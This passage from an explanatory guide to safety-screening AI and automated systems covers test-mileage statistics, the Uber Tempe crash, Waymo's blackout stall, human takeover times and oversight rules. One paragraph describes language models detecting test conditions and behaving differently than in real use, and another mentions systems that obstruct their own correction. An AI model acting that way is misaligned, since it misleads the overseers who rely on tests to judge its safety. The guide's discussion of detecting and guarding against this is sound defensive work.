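Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if *n* trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the trials alone cannot establish that. If the hospital group tries its program on 2,000 questions and nobody comes to harm, the rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At 200,000 questions a year, that would be about 300 cases of harm annually.

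The numbers become very large when the failure is as rare as a death on the road. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, examined how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. At the time, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, the figure reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. This would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and showing that they are somewhat better can take far longer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

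Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven about that far. It had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and drives millions more each week, so it has since passed 275 million. It still publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The 275 million figure also assumes that nobody dies, and a single death in the record would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

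For more common kinds of crash, the evidence is strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can download and check the data. A city deciding whether to admit these taxis can answer the question about expected danger much better than it could in 2018.

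The record is less informative about unforeseen situations, because the rule of three assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), from a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who explains that the inference holds only if the system and its use stay the same. Waymo's miles were driven with many versions of its software. Its cities also had no appreciable snowfall, so the record is no evidence of how the cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

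The trials must be independent too. If a thousand taxis each drive ten miles on an ordinary evening, that is close to a thousand separate trials. But an event that affects all of them at once, such as a power cut, is only one trial of how the fleet copes with that kind of event.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, which killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, shows how a system can fail when a situation contradicts an assumption in its design. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

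The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, it was on its second lap of a test route, travelling at roughly 45 miles an hour on a dry, lit road. The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path and response |
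|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Either stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
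| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car begins a plan to slow gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them standing still.

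Two further design decisions removed the remaining chances to help her, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software was not designed to brake hard just to make it less severe.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

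The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The finding about risk assessment is more useful to a screening team, because people at Uber knew about the danger. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block, and Uber had trained them for it. In the terms of ISO 21448, this was a known hazard, but Uber had not made handling it a software requirement.

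The operating limits didn't prevent the crash either. Uber allowed tests in the area only on mapped, non-highway routes, at up to 45 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within all of these limits, none of which restricted driving in the dark.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to account for people crossing the road anywhere, keep an object's history when its classification changed, and brake even when that could only make a collision less severe. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber could have made these changes before the crash, and might well have done so if reviewers had asked the operators what they met on the road and then checked how the software handled each item.

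### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), traffic lights stopped working and Waymo's taxis were stuck at junctions with hazard lights on. The company halted its service and resumed it a day later.

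Waymo had foreseen traffic lights without power. Its cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, the company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

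Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. It did not look to him like a software failure in the cars, and he thought the company should have suspended the service sooner. To find the problem beforehand, Waymo would have had to test what happened when hundreds of cars asked for help together, because repeated tests of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed it.

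Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. The same event can therefore make a car need help and cut it off from the people who provide it. Engineers who treat two such problems as unrelated will badly underestimate the risk. If one junction in 10,000 is dark and the network fails one time in 1,000, multiplying the two gives one chance in 10 million. But in a blackout both happen together, so the real figure could be hundreds of times higher. ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this kind of dependence when they argue that a risk is low because a situation is rare.

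There were no reported deaths from the stalled cars, and stopping was probably safer for each passenger than guessing. But it was a poor response for the city as a whole. Axios warns that hundreds of stalled taxis could obstruct the roads in an earthquake, flood or fire. Stanford CIS adds that some of the taxis were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if the operator handles each car separately.

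### Why the worst performance matters

In both cities the trouble began with something that human drivers handle routinely. Many failures of large language models also involve tasks that people find simple, even though the models can solve very hard problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people and surprising for a model to get wrong. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped in sets of four close variants.

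The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required models to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants, the same five averaged 86%. All five could answer at least one question in every family.

Much of the drop is arithmetic. A model with a 97% chance of being right each time, whose errors fall at random, will be right four times in a row only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The hospital could block a few topics if all the errors fell on them, but that won't work when errors are scattered, because the program can answer a question correctly in a test and get a slightly different version wrong the next day. The scores show that a correct answer in a test is weak evidence about the next similar question. They don't predict an error rate in ordinary use, since the researchers chose questions that would expose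 failures.

A test that reports only a model's best performance measures its ceiling. Kelly and colleagues argue that deployers also need to know its floor, meaning how well it performs when it has to be right every time. The floor matters more in unforeseen situations because the deployer doesn't choose what the system will face. Users are also likely to misjudge the floor, because they assume that a program that can explain a rare drug interaction can also count tablets in a photograph, as a person could. Errors also add up over long tasks. An AI agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete only 54% of its 20-step jobs without an error.

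Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. A hospital could have a second model check the first, but models tend to fail on the same things. If two models each misread 3% of photographs and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about one photograph in 1,100. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, the first eight models tested all failed the same 16% of items in all three runs. For counting tasks the share was 62%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 24 models and found that when five or more failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. A second model may still catch some errors, but the hospital should measure how many before relying on it. A different kind of check, such as a barcode on the medicine packet, is less likely to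 share the models' weaknesses.

### Can anyone screen for the unimaginable?

A team can test only the situations it can think of, so no list of test cases will ever be complete. Some people will object that this makes the question futile, but the limit accounts for fewer accidents than one might expect. Uber's operators had met people crossing mid-block, and Waymo had designed for dark traffic lights. A team could foresee many "unforeseeable" cases by asking the people who do the work what surprises them, and by asking what happens if several known problems occur together.

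A team can test how the system responds to new situations without knowing what they will be. Similarly, a fire drill shows whether people can leave a building, even though nobody knows where a fire would start. Four measures make a safe response more likely, but each has limits that the team should know.

**Operating limits** keep the system away from conditions that its developers have not tested. The hospital could restrict its program to adults and to 300 common medicines. Uber's software would not start outside a mapped route, but the company relied on operators to follow its weather limits. But designers can set limits only on things they have thought to measure. The hospital's program could check a medicine's name against a list, but a patient might ask about a permitted medicine without mentioning that she is pregnant.

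**Detection of unfamiliar inputs** means checking whether an input resembles what the developers trained and tested the system on. The problem is usually false alarms. Suppose 200 of the hospital's 200,000 questions are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the ordinary ones. It will flag 180 unfamiliar questions and 9,990 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 alerts will be correct. Staff may soon stop reading the alerts carefully. If the hospital makes the detector less sensitive, it will miss more of the unfamiliar questions. Some dangerous questions also look ordinary, so no check for unfamiliarity will flag them.

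Detecting an unfamiliar situation helps only if the system then responds safely. In Tempe, the software classified the woman as an unknown object several times. But its designers had decided it should treat unknown objects as stationary and ignore them unless they were directly in the car's path.

A **safe fallback** is what the system does when it meets a situation nobody foresaw. A car might come to a complete stop, and the hospital's program might pass the question to a pharmacist instead of answering. The team can test the fallback by cutting the network connection, feeding the program nonsense, or switching it off in the middle of a conversation.

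The hospital should also test the fallback under load, because the power cut in San Francisco overwhelmed one that worked well on ordinary days. The hospital receives about 550 questions a day. If the program passes on 2% of them, the pharmacists get 11, which they can easily handle. On the evening of the drug recall, 5,000 patients might write in, and the program might pass on half of their questions. That would be 2,500 questions, more than any pharmacy can answer in an evening. The hospital needs another plan for that case, perhaps a recorded message about the recalled drug and an instruction to ring an emergency number if symptoms appear.

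**Gradual release** limits how many people an unforeseen failure can hurt before someone notices it. The hospital might begin with one clinic, then five, and expand only while results stay within limits it set beforehand. ISO 21448 requires carmakers to plan how they will monitor cars in use before releasing them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that this monitoring includes checking whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate. Events worth recording include every emergency response and every unexpected takeover by a driver, because these can reveal a hazard before it injures anyone.

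A rare failure will probably not appear in a small trial, which is the weakness that the rule of three describes. Some failures also depend on the size of the deployment. Ten taxis in a blackout would not have created a backlog of requests, so a successful trial with ten would have been misleading. Each major update makes some of the earlier evidence out of date, so the hospital should run at least part of the trial again when the supplier changes the model.

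All of these tests assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use, which isn't always true. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and reduce pollution while the test ran. Engineers had programmed that deception, but language models can pick up on signs of a test without anyone having intended it, such as an implausibly tidy scenario or a made-up company name. Some then behave more cautiously than they otherwise would. For example, a model that passes a question to a pharmacist in a staged emergency might answer it itself in a real one.

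Testers can make this less likely by using real questions with the names removed, and by mixing test cases into ordinary traffic without putting patients at risk. They can also compare how often the model declines to answer in tests and in use. A large gap would be a warning, but its absence wouldn't prove that the model behaves the same way in rare emergencies. Safeguards that don't depend on the model's behaviour are therefore more useful. For example, separate software can block every answer about a medicine that isn't on the approved list, whether or not the model has recognised the test.

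How much uncertainty a team should accept depends mainly on the fallback. If the hospital's program can stop at any moment and leave patients no worse off than before, the hospital can tolerate many unknowns and learn from a careful release. The automatic infusion pump in intensive care is a harder case because a patient could die if the pump gives a wrong dose or stops. The hospital should not deploy it unless a nurse can take over in time.

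## Can people take back control?

A nurse can stop an automatic insulin infusion pump by pressing a button, but the patient still needs insulin. The nurse then has to work out the next dose, give it, and deal with whatever the pump did before anyone reached it. Suppliers tend to call all of this "human control" or "keeping a human in the loop". A screening team should split this into four abilities, because a system can offer one of them and lack the rest.

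### Stopping, overriding, resuming and undoing

| Ability | Infusion pump | Program that answers patients' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | A nurse switches the pump off | The hospital takes the program offline |
| Override one decision | A nurse gives 4 units of insulin where the pump calculated 6 | A pharmacist corrects one answer before it goes out |
| Resume the whole task | Nurses calculate and give every dose | Pharmacists answer all 550 questions a day |
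| Undo what the system did | A nurse gives glucose to counteract the insulin, which nobody can take back out | A pharmacist sends a correction, which may arrive after the patient has taken the tablets |

Stopping the system is enough for the program, because patients can ring the pharmacy instead, but it is not enough for the pump. Overriding a decision suits isolated mistakes, and it requires somebody to look at each decision before it takes effect.

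Whether people can resume the task depends more on the organisation than on the machine. If the hospital group cuts its pharmacists from twelve to three after launching the program, the remaining three won't be able to answer 550 questions a day, whatever controls the program has. Buyers easily forget about undoing mistakes, yet it can be the most valuable of the four, because people have longer to notice a mistake if they can reverse it.

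A system can also have a control that is little use in practice. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which an emergency braking system braked for no reason. Drivers should have been able to override it by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 could not, although 16 of the 32 had received the kind of information found in a car's manual.

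### Six conditions for real control

To take back control, a person must notice that something is wrong, understand it, and have the authority to act, a working means of acting, enough time, and the skill to do the task. All six conditions are necessary, so a nurse who meets five of them but doesn't have enough time can't take back control.

The conditions overlap with those in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). According to the paper, oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions.

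| Condition | What it means for the nurse | Closest condition in Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The alarm stands out from the ward's other alarms | Epistemic access |
| Understanding | The nurse can tell whether the pump, the sensor or the patient is the problem | Epistemic access |
| Authority | The nurse may override the pump without first finding a doctor | Causal power |
| Working means | Manual mode works, and there is a syringe at the bedside | Causal power |
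| Time | The nurse can act before the patient comes to harm | Epistemic access and causal power |
| Skill | The nurse can calculate the dose unaided | Supports all the others |

Self-control and fitting intentions also matter, though they have no row of their own. Self-control includes being able to keep paying attention. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, Sterz and colleagues count the oversight as ineffective, however good the controls are. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A recruiter who must both fill a post with the candidate who seems best and correct a program's unfairness has a conflict of interest, and may leave the unfairness uncorrected. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers cannot rule out bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work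 satisfying.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates noticing and understanding into whether the relevant information is available, whether the person detects it, and whether they interpret it correctly. A team can use these distinctions to decide what to fix. If a sensor reading is hidden, the display needs improving, but if nurses see the reading and misjudge it, they need training or clearer standards.

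Related work on "meaningful human control" grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of its surroundings, and it must be possible to trace what it does to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires that someone be able to intervene while the system is acting. A driver can't override an airbag in the milliseconds before it inflates, but the engineers who decided when it should inflate can answer for that decision. The two conditions therefore suit systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene. For systems that rely on a person stepping in, the six conditions are easier to test than these two.

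A system may also obstruct correction itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) calls this active loss of control and distinguishes it from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing the system.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the person left in charge of an automated system is often unable to control it. She was writing about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits.

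1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. People are bad at watching. Even someone highly motivated cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to do the watching, and then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks.
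3. The watcher often can't tell whether the system is right. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. At best the watcher can judge whether the results look acceptable.
4. A watcher lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly has only minimal information.
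5. Taking over needs skills that fade without use.
6. Takeovers happen when something has already gone wrong. The operator therefore needs to be more skilled than usual, and less busy.

Bainbridge concludes that automation gives operators a task that only someone already controlling the system could do. Reliability makes this worse because operators get little practice when a system rarely fails. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most investment in operator training.

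The third premise is weaker for some of today's AI systems than it was for a plant controller. A pharmacist can check an answer about paracetamol against a reference book in a minute, even if writing the answer would have taken five. The premise is stronger for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because checking each one could take as long as doing the work. The second premise depends on how often operators have to intervene. Bainbridge notes that those who deal with alarms throughout the day get plenty of practice.

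None of this is an argument against automation itself. If shutting a system down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends doing it automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, the system needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

Bainbridge also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a good controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. An infusion pump might keep a patient's blood sugar steady as an infection develops by repeatedly raising the insulin dose. The blood sugar reading looks normal until the pump can no longer compensate. An alarm on the dose as well as the blood sugar would alert the nurse much sooner.

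In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's method to the human factors profession. They object that it commonly treats people as parts of a work system, much like mechanical components. A list of what operators can't do can encourage this. But Bainbridge also observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, which suggests that designers can often help most by giving them more time.

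### Control as a time budget

A person can prevent a harm only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time until the harm

The time needed to act includes the time the action takes to have an effect, such as the time a car takes to stop after the driver brakes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes control as a continuing loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and lists too little reaction time among the ways to lose control.

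Researchers have measured these times most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves under some conditions and alert the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and defines takeover time as the time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over.

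Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres a second) is 7 seconds, or 210 metres, from a stationary lorry when it alerts its driver to take over. Stopping on a dry road takes about 60 metres of hard braking, so the driver has about 150 metres, or 5 seconds, in which to start braking.

| | Average driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Time before braking | 2.72 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Distance covered by then | 82 metres | 180 metres |
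| Result | Stops 68 metres short of the lorry | Hits the lorry at about 76 km/h |

Some drivers take much longer than average to take back control. Liang and colleagues warn that setting the time allowed by the mean, by which 7 seconds would seem generous, can put these slower drivers in danger.

After first touching the brake, a driver still needs time to regain control of the car. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* analysed 540 takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, just over 7 seconds in total. One driver took 21.2 seconds to regain control after reacting.

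A longer warning helps only up to a point, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Suggested warning times in the literature range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the suggested buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. This would require good predictions, and the review describes the prediction methods as still in development.

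Some cars on the road fall far short of these figures. The tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* used two real vehicles that sometimes drifted out of their lane. On average, one asked the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. No driver could rely on such a short warning. A buyer who asked only whether the car issues takeover requests would not learn that they come too late.

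### A time budget for a software agent

People also have limited time to take back control of a software agent, though the harm usually builds up through many small actions. Suppose the hospital group uses an agent to remove duplicate appointments from its booking system. One night the agent misreads a change in the data and starts cancelling genuine appointments, two every second. An alarm goes off after 100 cancellations.

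| Step | Time needed | Appointments cancelled by the end |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm goes off | 50 seconds | 100 |
| A clerk sees it | 3 minutes | 460 |
| The clerk works out what is happening | 4 minutes | 940 |
| The clerk decides to stop the agent | 1 minute | 1,060 |
| The stop takes effect | 35 seconds | 1,130 |

The 35-second figure comes from a real system. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Stating such a limit is useful because a tester can check it, but few organisations do so. The limit doesn't include the time it takes somebody to give the order. In the hospital's case, an instant stop after the order would save 70 appointments, while halving the time the clerk takes to see the alarm would save 180.

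The hospital could prevent far more harm by delaying cancellation messages. A cancelled appointment does little damage until the patient hears about it, and the clerk can restore it from a backup. If the booking system holds every message for 15 minutes, the clerk will stop the agent with more than five minutes to spare, before any patient receives a wrong message. This works only if the clerk can also stop the messages, which a separate program may send. The hospital could also make the agent wait for approval after 50 cancellations, a limit it would reach before the alarm went off.

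### Drivers who watched and did not act

A driver who is already looking at the road may still not take back control in time. When Volvo researchers tested this on a track near Gothenburg, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit an object while looking at it (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*). Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed what those drivers did second by second in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

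For 30 minutes, each participant supervised what seemed to be a highly reliable automated car as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The researchers had told participants that the car had limits, including objects in the lane, and that they must step in when needed. Anyone who looked away too much got a reminder. Then the vehicle in front swerved and revealed either a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car, about 60 metres or 3 seconds ahead. The automated car did not brake or give a warning.

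Having to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to whether drivers crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not. Whether the object was a bag or a car also made little difference. None of the drivers who crashed braked, and about half of them never began to steer.

Trust made the largest difference. After the drive, participants rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. Nearly all those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. They noticed the object in time but used up their 3 seconds waiting for the car to deal with it.

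The ratings came after the event, so the crash may have influenced them, and people on a test track may take more risks than they would on a road. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on instructions and reminders, because these drivers had received both. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge.

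### Professionals who accept wrong advice

People who receive advice from an AI system usually have more than 3 seconds to check it, but they may not use the time. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received sound advice, and the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the errors scored 73.3%.

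The trial was small, and the advice was wrong in half of all cases, far more often than any hospital would accept. If anything, the high error rate makes the result more worrying, because doctors who see one error a month will probably be less alert than doctors who see three in an hour.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants were given reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. They could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Payment and feedback for each answer improved performance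 but did not remove the effect. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer with little scrutiny. Solving puzzles is very different from treating patients, and the participants had no professional duty to check the answers. However, doctors in Pakistan who had both training and a duty to check made the same kind of mistake.

Sterz and colleagues list two remedies that fit these findings. People can form their own judgement before they see the system's, and trainers can expose them to the system's mistakes. Both take time, and research on such measures has had inconsistent results.

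To measure how often its pharmacists catch wrong answers, a hospital could plant 50 among those they review in a month, with a block that keeps the planted answers from reaching patients, and count how many the pharmacists correct. That count would replace the guess behind the estimate of 40 harms a year. The hospital shouldn't plant too many, because Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

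### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
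- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 26 also requires the organisation that deploys the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover most of the six conditions. Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven because it mixes concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limits. They also point out that it names only automation bias among many relevant psychological effects, and that it mentions interpreting the output but not the input.

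The list also covers stopping and overriding the system better than resuming the work without it or undoing its effects. It requires that people be able to decide not to use the system, but it does not require an employer to keep enough staff to do the work without it. "Reverse" applies only to the output, and a reversed decision may already have had consequences. The list also sets no time limit. A deployer that complies with Article 14 therefore still has to work out its own time limit and fallback.

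### Pausing without switching off

A stop button can be a poor tool because it is so drastic. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of emergency braking in lorries. The system may brake needlessly when cars join a motorway just in front of a lorry, so some drivers switch it off before a junction and sometimes forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a set time, after which it comes back on and notifies the driver.

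Herrmann calls the general idea "intervenability". An intervention temporarily changes what a system does, or changes it in a single case, while the system stays ready in the background. He distinguishes six levels of intervention by how much planning they require. At the lowest, someone briefly interrupts the system or rejects one decision. Further up, people take over the details themselves, change a threshold for one case, experiment to see what a change does, or adjust how the system will treat future cases. At the highest level, they manage the side effects across several systems at once.

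A pharmacist might suspend all of the hospital program's answers about one recalled drug until morning while it goes on answering other questions. Herrmann would also have the system record each intervention. If pharmacists suspend answers about the same drug every week, the hospital should change the program permanently so that people don't have to keep correcting the same fault.

The proposal is sensible but largely untested. Herrmann says the levels come from theory and nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind. An automatic restart could be dangerous on an infusion pump if the nurse hadn't finished, so the length of the pause would need testing. The buttons will also achieve little without managers' support, since many employees will reject a system's decision only if they know their employer will back them.

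### Approval before irreversible steps

Nobody can watch every step that a fast agent takes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, released by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, calls for human approval before critical or irreversible steps, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. The booking agent could read records and draft a list of duplicates unsupervised, but it would need a clerk's approval before cancelling a large batch or messaging patients.

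Requiring approval gives the clerk time to step in, because nothing happens until the clerk answers, but it doesn't ensure that the clerk pays attention. If the agent asks for approval 300 times a day and each request takes a minute to check properly, checking them all takes five hours. A clerk who also has other work will soon be clicking "approve" without reading. The hospital should therefore reserve approval for the few steps that would be hard to reverse, and make the rest reversible. It should also check how often clerks refuse. A clerk who has approved 5,000 requests in a row may have a very good agent or may have stopped checking, and the hospital can only tell which by planting errors and seeing whether the clerk catches them.

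The person also needs to see what they are approving. A clerk learns little from the request "Cancel 412 appointments?" If the request also includes ten randomly chosen appointments and the agent's usual total of about 20 cancellations a night, the clerk has a reason to stop.

### Who gets the blame

Some critics argue that human oversight often protects the company more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person put in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology and its maker in a similar way, by bearing the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails, despite having had limited control over it.

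The Uber crash in Tempe is an imperfect example. Arizona prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had chosen to watch a television show and deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a car that rarely needed intervention, and had built software that gave no useful warning.

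Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have enough causal power, knowledge and self-control. An employer that has not provided these has no good grounds for holding the operator responsible. People seem to sense this. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash than those who had a choice. Such overseers could be held officially responsible for something they do not feel they caused.

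Blame also affects how well oversight works. If a pharmacist has to file a report after every override but not after accepting an answer, accepting is safer for the pharmacist even when it is worse for the patient. Adding more people doesn't necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility because it was divided between them. A screening team can ask the supplier and its own managers who would answer for a serious error, and check whether that person meets all six conditions. If not, the team should change the job or move the responsibility.

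### When adding a person makes things worse

Oversight can also lower performance. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better alone, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better alone.

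Suppose the hospital's pharmacists review all 200,000 answers before they go out and correct 60% of the 2,000 wrong ones, leaving 800. If they also wrongly change 0.8% of the 198,000 right answers, they add 1,584 errors, for a total of 2,384. The service is then less accurate than the program alone. The review improves accuracy only if the pharmacists wrongly change fewer than about 0.6% of the right answers.

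However, pharmacists who make a system less accurate overall may still make patients safer if they catch dangerous errors and add only trivial ones. The experiments measured performance on ordinary tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether people can stop a system in a rare emergency. The finding is a good reason not to assume that a reviewer helps, but it doesn't justify removing people's ability to stop the system.

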